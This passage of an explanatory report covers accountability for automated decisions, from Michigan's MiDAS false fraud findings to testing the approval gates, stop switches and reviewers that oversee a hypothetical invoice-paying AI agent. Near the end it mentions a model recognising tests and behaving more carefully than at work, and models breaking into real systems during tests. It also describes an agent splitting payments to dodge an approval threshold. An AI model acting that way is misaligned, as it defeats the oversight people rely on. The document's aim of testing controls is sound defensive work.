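3. If no answer came, it found fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the person wrote that the mistake was unintentional.
4. It sent notices demanding the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.
5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment, then seized tax refunds and finally wages.

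Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS was not programmed to determine. Many of its flags were also wrong because the agency averaged wages over a whole quarter. For example, someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the eight for which they correctly claimed benefits.

The agency often failed to give people proper notice. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted the questionnaire to her online account the following May, and a year later it found that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, understandably, since she was no longer claiming benefits. In its notices, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid but not why it thought the person had lied. It also didn't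 tell people that they could appeal late if they had a good reason.

People who did appeal usually won. Michigan Public (2016) reported the state auditor's finding that 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal. Government Technology reported that judges mentioned a problem with the system's data in many of their decisions. An agency that read the appeals it lost would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

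But few people appealed. The agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, and a lawsuit settlement later made it suspend collection and review them. The agency's announcement of the results, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), counts 4,955 cases resolved through appeals and 62,784 in which the person never appealed. Appeals therefore reached about 7% of the cases. The review of the rest found:

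| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The reversals total about 44,000, or 70% of the cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported an earlier count, with an error rate of 93% in the first 22,427 computer-only cases. A reversal does not always mean the person owed nothing. The agency said most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud.

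Adding an investigator helped, but a 44% error rate is still far too high. One likely reason is that staff could make findings using the same decision rules as the computer, so their check was not independent. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review each recommended decision, but to send the case to a manager whenever the examiner disagreed with the computer's recommendation. That would have made it easier to agree than to disagree, and a better design would require the same effort for both.

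The reasons for reversal show how much of a review could be automated. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. Averaged wages accounted for 72%, and a program could list those cases with one query. Another 7.5% were reversed because of information that arrived after the decision, which a program could find by rerunning the case with the current file. In 15%, the agency had to contact the person for new information.

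The repair was slow and incomplete. In August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million. Some of the correction letters, like the accusations before them, did not reach the people they were meant for. Kristen Mendyk, from whom the state had collected nearly $6,000, had moved, and the post office returned the letter about her new decision as undeliverable.

A separate lawsuit ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement, after nearly nine years. Bridge Michigan reported that about 3,200 people shared it, whereas the agency attributed about 40,000 false accusations to computer errors, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The settlement covered only people who had lost money without a chance to be heard. They also had to register and file a claim by deadlines in April 2023, according to the Michigan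 Attorney General's *Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency False Fraud Class Action Deadline Nears* (2023), so people who had missed earlier notices could lose out again if they missed this one.

### Finding every affected decision

A firm that keeps good logs can start looking for other victims as soon as one complaint succeeds. Suppose version 32 of the invoice agent's prompt instructed it to refuse any invoice whose payee name had changed. That version was in use for nine working days, from 16 to 26 November, until the plumber complained. The numbers below are assumptions.

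1. Identify the faulty version. The log entry for the plumber's invoice names prompt 32. The firm runs the invoice several times with prompts 31 and 32 to confirm that the prompt was the cause.
2. Query the log for every decision made with prompt 32. At 2,000 a day, that is 18,000. Searching by version is safer than searching by date, because a few jobs may have used the old prompt on those days. The firm adds any later decision that relied on a note the faulty version saved in memory.
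3. Re-run all 18,000 with the corrected prompt and the payment tool switched off. Prompt 32 refused 540 invoices, and the corrected agent would pay 450 of them. It would also hold 30 that prompt 32 paid.
4. Rank the cases by harm and suspend the consequences, such as blocks on a supplier's account, while people check them.
5. Have a person decide, then notify the suppliers. At three minutes each, the 540 refusals and 30 doubtful payments take 28.5 hours.
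6. Repair the damage. For the payments that should not have gone out, this means a compensating action.

The reviewer should look at the 90 refusals that both versions agree on, because both versions run on the same model and may make the same mistake. A random sample of the payments they agree on is worth checking for the same reason.

The 450 wrongly refused invoices do not all need the same treatment:

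| Situation | Invoices | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reported the supplier to a shared fraud register | 15 | Phones the supplier, withdraws the report and pays the same day |
| Overdue, and the supplier is a sole trader or small firm | 90 | Pays the next day, with interest |
| Overdue, larger supplier | 180 | Pays within two days, with interest |
| Not yet due | 165 | Pays on the due date and explains the error |

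Ranking by amount alone would give a different order. A large supplier can probably wait two days for 20,000 euros, but a sole trader could lose other customers over a false fraud report, even if the refused invoice was for 200 euros.

The firm should pay all 450 without asking anybody to apply. It should still send each of them a letter, because it cannot tell from the log whether a late payment led to an overdraft fee or a missed rent payment. The firm should use the letter to admit the error, say what it has corrected and name somebody who can deal with further losses. If a letter comes back, somebody should phone the recipient.

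### Why a re-run may give a different answer

A model chooses each piece of its output partly at random, a process called sampling, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions. Suppose prompt 32 made the agent refuse invoices like the plumber's 30% of the time. In a single re-run with the same faulty prompt, the agent would have a 70% chance of approving the invoice, and the firm might wrongly conclude that nothing was broken. The chance of the agent approving it in all of ten re-runs is only about 3%, so repeating the test is an easy way to avoid this mistake.

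The data may also have changed. If a clerk has since put the plumber's new surname in the supplier record, even the faulty version will now pay. The model may be gone too, because vendors retire old versions, and a newer one might produce a different result for reasons unrelated to the fault.

The audit entry already contains the versions and the outcome. To make a re-run comparable, the firm also has to store:

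- the complete prompt, including whatever the agent read from memory
- the documents and the reply to every tool call, as they were at the time
- the sampling settings
- the model's full original output.

The firm cannot recreate a deleted invoice from its fingerprint, so it has to keep the files for at least as long as somebody can appeal. During a re-run, the harness should give the agent the stored replies, so only the prompt differs between the two tests. Some vendors let customers fix the random seed, the number that starts the sampling, but this doesn't always guarantee identical output.

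The firm often does not need to reproduce the old decision. The log shows that the agent refused to pay the plumber, and the current facts show that the firm should pay. Reproducing the decision matters when the firm wants to know why the agent went wrong and who else was affected. If the vendor has retired the model, a person can still read the stored record and decide the case again.

### Citron's technological due process

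*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, described most of the problems with MiDAS five years before the system began. American law requires the government to give people notice and a hearing before it takes away something like a benefit. When an agency makes a general rule, it often has to publish a proposal and invite comments instead. Citron argued that automated systems both decide individual cases and make general rules, without the safeguards that apply to either.

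Programmers changed more than 900 rules while translating them into code for Colorado's benefits system. The system also made caseworkers enter whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", a question that no state or federal policy required. If the system did not treat an applicant as homeless, nobody could easily tell whether a caseworker had entered the wrong facts or a programmer had written the wrong rule.

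Even a hearing may not help, because the officer may trust the computer too much, and an expert who could explain its error is expensive. US courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost. Let F be the expert's fee, L the loss from a wrong decision, and q the amount by which the expert's work reduces the chance of error. In a single case, the expert is worth paying for if

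q × L > F

Citron's objection is that correcting software also corrects future decisions, at almost no extra cost. For N cases, the comparison should be

N × q × L > F

If the fee is $50,000, the loss is $5,000 and q is 0.2, hiring the expert saves only $1,000 in one case but covers the fee after 50 cases. MiDAS made tens of thousands of findings.

Citron proposed several remedies besides this change to the test:

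- Systems should keep audit trails of the facts and rules behind each part of a decision.
- Hearing officers should receive training about computer error and explain in writing how far they relied on the computer.
- Agencies should publish the source code and let the public comment on a system's design.
- Independent policy experts should write test cases, and agencies should run them before launch and after every change of policy.
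- Decisions that require discretion should stay with people.

The test cases and written reasons also work well for AI agents. Publishing the code helps less, because the model's weights do not contain readable rules, though the harness may. An audit trail can record what a model read and did, but not necessarily a rule it applied.

The last proposal is more debatable now than in 2008, because current models can consider circumstances that their programmers did not anticipate, which software then could not do. *A Right to a Human Decision* examines four grounds for a right to have a person decide, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part, and concludes that none justifies such a right in general. The Michigan figures partly support this, since investigators were involved in thousands of wrong findings. But a person accused of fraud still needs somebody who can hear their side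 and has the authority to cancel the penalty, even if a model would have reached the right answer.

### Rights to review and explanation in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

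The main doubt is over the word "solely", because an organisation can argue that a person made the decision even if an official only glanced at each recommendation before approving it. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An outsider will still find it hard to prove how much an official relied on the machine, though a log showing that the official approved a case four seconds after opening it would help.

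The wording of Article 22 may also change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a proposed reform would no longer frame it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations on the final text come next.

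Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including systems for granting or reclaiming public benefits. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, who must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The article applies even when a human took part in the decision, so it covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

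The main doubt about Article 86 is that an explanation does not reopen the decision. Someone in Cahoo's position could learn that the agency had treated silence as fraud, but would need some other law to make the agency reconsider. The article also sets no deadline for the explanation, which matters to a person with 30 days to appeal.

It is also unclear when the right takes effect in practice. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, but it did not delay Article 86, which depends on that classification. Systems already in use when those rules start to apply, in December 2027, are generally exempt from them unless their design changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

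## Testing whether the controls work

A firm can specify an approval gate, a stop switch and an appeals process and still discover during an incident that one of them has never worked. Financial auditors face the same problem with controls that exist only on paper, and they have a standard way of testing for it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States, covers this testing in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing the controls behind a company's accounts.

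### Design and operation

The standard distinguishes effective design from effective operation. A control is effectively designed if it would prevent or detect serious errors and fraud when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it works as designed in practice and the person who performs it has that competence and authority.

A control can pass one test and fail the other. If the invoice agent can split a payment to stay below the approval threshold, the approval rule has a design fault, even if Okafor reads each request carefully. If Okafor goes on holiday and lends a colleague the login, the design is fine but the control has stopped operating.

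| | Design | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would the control work if everyone followed it? | Did it work on real payments? |
| Usual evidence | Interviews, observation and documents | The same, plus performing the control again on past cases |
| Test of the approval gate | Follow one invoice from its arrival to the bank statement | Check 60 approvals from across the year again |

In a walkthrough, an auditor follows a single transaction, using the same documents and software as the staff and asking questions at each important step. The PCAOB considers this ordinarily sufficient for testing a control's design.

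The PCAOB ranks four types of evidence that a control is operating, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents and re-performing the control. Asking is never enough by itself. Okafor will say that every invoice gets a proper look, and will probably check each one properly while an auditor is watching. The log records only that Okafor clicked "approve". To re-perform the control, an auditor takes the invoice, the order and the delivery note and decides whether to approve the invoice, without knowing what Okafor decided. Only re-performing the control would reveal approvals of bad invoices.

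The tests also have to cover enough time. A US auditor's opinion on internal control applies to a single date, the end of the company's financial year. A company whose weak control let a supplier's money go missing in March can therefore replace that control in the autumn and still receive a clean opinion, if the new one has run long enough for the auditor to test it. A firm that wants to claim its gate worked all year has to sample the whole year, because 60 approvals from December can't show whether the gate worked in August. Even 60 faultless approvals spread over the year are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5%, or 1,250 of the 25,000 payments the gate holds each year.

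The PCAOB does not require a control to work every time. That is reasonable when a person does the review, but a single payment that bypassed the gate shows that there is a way around it, and an agent could use it 2,000 times a day.

Automated controls generally need less testing, because a program that compares amounts correctly will keep doing so unless somebody changes it. A checker built on a model needs more. In Jing's tests, models often gave conflicting answers when they judged the same case five times, and a vendor may update the model without the firm's approval. The firm should test such a checker as it would test a human one, on many cases and at intervals, and again after every update.

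### What public documents reveal

A firm choosing an agent product can rarely re-perform anything, so it has to rely mostly on what the maker publishes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents to find out how much a reader could learn about the agents' controls. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

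For each function, a coder recorded whether the document clearly described it (present), mentioned it without enough detail (partial), left the matter open (unclear) or showed that it was missing (absent). The rules were strict:

- A checkpoint had to come before a consequential action. A general promise of a "human in the loop" counted as partial.
- An independent validator had to be separate from the agent or use meaningfully different evidence. Calling the same model again did not automatically count.
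- Recovery meant repairing an outside effect, so retrying a failed task did not count.
- Contestability required a way for someone to challenge an action and get a review or a remedy. A feedback form alone was partial at best.

| Function | Present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Limits on authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
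| Escalation | 7 | 43 | 10 | 3 |
| Checkpoint before the action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validator | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery from outside effects | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to contest the action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Three rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one document.)

The audit counted documents, not products, so its figure of 2 in 63 does not mean that only two agents can undo their mistakes. Another 38 documents said something about recovery. Most documents mention review, validation or rollback but do not explain when the review happens, what the validator checks or which effects the rollback covers. A buyer could not carry out even the design half of an audit with so little information.

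The 17 sources that were not research papers showed the same pattern. Eleven clearly described access to tools, one described a checkpoint and none described recovery. This weakens the explanation that research papers leave out controls such as an appeals process because they describe what is new about a system, and few researchers would consider such a process part of their contribution. The audit is also limited because a single person did the coding. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that were unusually detailed about how agents run, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common these controls are in use.

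Telukunta and colleagues rated 35 public deployments more harshly, placing all of them in the lowest band of their maturity scale. This is partly because their scoring formula gives most of the weight to a deployment's weakest area. None of the 22 tools they examined fully covered the risks of agents interacting, so deployments were always likely to score low in that area, and therefore overall.

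Shi and DiFranzo suggest that researchers distinguish between a control that is documented, one that somebody has observed in action and one that changes an outcome. The last goes beyond the auditors' two tests, because a gate could check every payment as designed for a year without stopping a bad one. The direct way to find out whether a control changes outcomes is to run the same cases with and without it, as Jing did with the sandbox.

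### A test for each condition

The invoice firm can test each of the seven conditions for a working control. The pass marks below suit this firm, and other firms would set their own based on how much harm they can tolerate.

| Condition | Test | Pass mark | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Match every payment on the bank statement to a log entry by reference, payee and amount | No unmatched payments | A payment that the log does not contain |
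| Integrity | Change a digit in one copy of the log, delete the last ten entries from another, and run the check on both | The check rejects both copies | It accepts the shortened copy, because nobody compared it with the root held outside the firm |
| Independence | Give the agent and the checker the same 400 faulty invoices | If each misses about 40, they have at most 8 misses in common | They have 20 or more in common |
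| Decidability | Have two people separately judge, from the records alone, whether 50 past payments followed the rules | They agree on at least 48 and never answer "can't tell" | A missing field, or two readings of the same rule |
| Timeliness | Make a test copy of the agent pay invoices twice, and time the halt | 12 minutes from the first duplicate to the last | Somebody acknowledges the alert and the payments continue |
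| Reversibility | Corrupt three records in a test database, have a clerk change a fourth, and repair the damage from last night's backup | Within an hour, the three are correct and the clerk's change is intact | The backup is missing, or restoring it erases the clerk's change |
| Authority | Raise a test alarm on a Saturday night | The person on duty halts the agent without asking permission | That person phones somebody else first |

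The 12 minutes come from the firm's tolerance of 50 duplicate payments. A company without such a figure could use the 30-minute limit OpenAI set for its research teams.

Matching payments to the log shows that the agent used no other route last month, but not what happens when the gate breaks. To test that, someone has to disconnect the gate and submit ten ordinary payments. The firm passes if no payment goes out while the gate is disconnected, an alarm reaches a person, and each payment goes out exactly once after the gate is reconnected. If a payment goes out early, either the payment tool treats no response from the gate as approval or the payment took another route. The firm should use an account that holds only a few euros, because any payment that goes out during the test sends real money.

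The same test works for a central stop system. OpenAI can check whether Control Room fails closed by switching it off and counting the jobs still running 35 seconds later.

Several of these tests can be automated. A program can match payments every night and check an altered log after every software update. The halt drill takes up people's time, so most firms will run it less often. They may also be tempted to schedule it for a quiet weekday morning with the IT department standing by, which measures only the best case. An unannounced drill on a Saturday tests both timeliness and authority.

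### Drills with deliberate faults

In chaos engineering, engineers who run large online services break parts of their own systems on purpose. The aim, as Telukunta and colleagues put it, is to verify that safety mechanisms work "in practice rather than on paper".

Jing published one of the few sets of fault tests for an agent's approval gate, which passed 28 of the 32 tests. Jing chose the faults, so the pass rate doesn't estimate how the gate would handle everything that could go wrong. Even if the faults had been a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The four failures matter more than the rate, because a builder can fix each one and run all 32 tests again.

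Drills are particularly good at finding faults that produce no error message. A reviewer who read only the surviving entries in Jing's log would not have noticed that others were missing. Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests exposed the same kind of fault in undo commands.

Those drills tested software. Published results are much harder to find for halt drills that include the people who must decide whether to halt, so real incidents have to serve as evidence. In September, according to Stan, OpenAI's alert reached a staff member within minutes but the automatic stop failed, so a drill that ended when somebody acknowledged the alert would have counted as a success.

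### Known errors in the reviewer's queue

Re-performing old approvals shows how often a reviewer was wrong, but it is slow, and real forgeries are too rare for the firm to measure how many a reviewer catches. The firm can plant forgeries of its own. Airports have run a similar test for decades with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The software adds a fake item to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again with the fake item removed, because the bag could also contain a real weapon.

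For the invoice firm, seeding the queue could work like this:

1. Somebody outside the accounts team prepares faulty invoices, based on errors and forgeries that the firm has really received.
2. A program mixes three a day into the 100 riskiest payments that people review, and records them on a list that the reviewers cannot read.
3. The payment tool refuses everything on the list, so a seeded invoice costs nothing if a reviewer approves it.
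4. The reviewer learns the result immediately after deciding.
5. The log then labels the invoice as a test, which keeps it out of the error counts and the agent's future training data.

Suppose the reviewers catch 36 of the first 50, which takes 17 working days. The estimated catch rate is 72%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 50) ≈ 0.12

The true rate is therefore probably between 60% and 84%. Of the 16 real errors a day in that queue, the reviewers would catch about 10 to 13. If the firm wants at least 70%, it has not yet shown that it meets that standard. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many seeded invoices, or 67 working days.

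Fifty is also too few for judging one person. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. A screener needed about 100 images for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation between people's scores reflected real differences in skill and the rest was chance. They cite advice to require at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for somebody. A standard formula, which fitted their data well, gives the factor k by which a test must grow to raise its reliability from r₁ to r₂:

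k = r₂(1 − r₁) / (r₁(1 − r₂))

Going from 0.7 to 0.8 takes 1.7 times as many images, or about 171, and reaching 0.9 takes about 386. A reviewer who sees three seeded invoices a day would need half a year to reach 386. The firm can use the first 50 to judge the control, but it should not discipline anyone based on them.

The margin of error also holds only if seeded invoices are as hard to spot as real ones. Airports can check this with covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through security. Buser and colleagues found that 474 screeners' scores on the projected images predicted their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests. An earlier study they cite found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another. Their result is good evidence that the scores identify the better screeners, but someone who catches 72% of fake items may not catch 72% of real ones. The firm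 can run its own covert test by having an outsider send a few forged invoices to its normal address.

People are less likely to notice errors they rarely see, so seeding fake ones, with immediate feedback, should also make reviewers more alert. The effect is larger where real errors are rarer. Three seeded invoices barely change the error rate among the riskiest 100, which already contain 16 errors. Among the 20 payments a day that the firm picks at random from the rest, only about one in 475 is wrong, and a single seeded invoice raises that to one in 20. The catch rate measured there holds only while the seeding continues, so if the firm measures for a month and stops, its reviewers will probably become less careful than the figures suggest.

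With more frequent seeding, reviewers would see about 24 fake errors for every real one in that random sample. They could come to treat a suspicious invoice as a test they have passed instead of a reason to phone the supplier. The immediate result helps because it shows them which invoices are real and still need action.

Seeding also doesn't prevent people from tiring. According to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, performance in long searches for rare targets often declines within 30 minutes, and one study of airport screeners found a decline after ten minutes when the workload was high. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, although the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. Reviewing an invoice for three minutes is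 a different task, so the firm should spread the seeded invoices over the day and compare the catch rate in the first hour with the rate in the fifth.

### How tests mislead

People easily mistake a complete set of approvals for a working review. Shi and DiFranzo warn that better logging can make this worse, because a detailed record looks like oversight even if nobody has gained the power to stop or repair anything. The remedy is to ask for evidence beyond the paperwork, such as the results of re-performing decisions and seeding errors, and a list of the payments the control stopped.

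Results from seeded errors can also mislead once people have a reason to care about the score. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results with projected images. At one airport, screeners thought that about a third of those images looked unrealistic, and a screener who learns to recognise fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons. A reviewer can also catch 50 out of 50 seeded invoices by refusing every invoice. The firm should therefore also count good invoices that were wrongly refused, use the results mainly for training and replace the seeded invoices regularly. The PCAOB similarly requires auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them. Covert tests are still useful for checking whether the score reflects how well reviewers find real errors.

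A model may recognise a test from details such as an invoice from "Example Supplies Ltd" and behave more carefully than it does at work, a problem that auditors of paper offices had to a lesser degree. Tests based on last month's real invoices, with a few fields changed, are harder to recognise. The firm can also compare test results with live ones. The agent gets 1% of live payments wrong, so it should make about 20 errors on 2,000 test invoices of the same kinds. If it makes only four, the test is too easy or the model has recognised it.

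Neither method rules out a model behaving differently when its input looks like a test. It is better to test the controls without relying on the model. A simple program can send the gate a payment that is too large or lacks approval, and the gate should refuse it. If the gate refuses the worst requests the agent could make, the firm depends much less on knowing how the agent would behave.

Testing an AI agent can affect real systems. Kovacs, of the trade publication SecurityWeek, links tests run by the security firm Irregular to the cases in which Anthropic's and Meta's models broke into real systems. Testers should first confirm with an ordinary program that the test environment cannot reach the outside world, and give the agent only credentials that do not work on real systems.

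All of these tests depend on someone being willing to report a failure. If P. Lindqvist's team pays invoices and also tests the gate, a drill that delays 2,000 payments is bad for the team even when the drill succeeds. The PCAOB tells outside auditors not to use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. The tester should therefore report to the directors, who should see the failures before the team can explain them away. An outside auditor can then repeat a few tests without announcing in advance which ones. The firm also pays that auditor, so it should show the results to the bank and to its own large suppliers.
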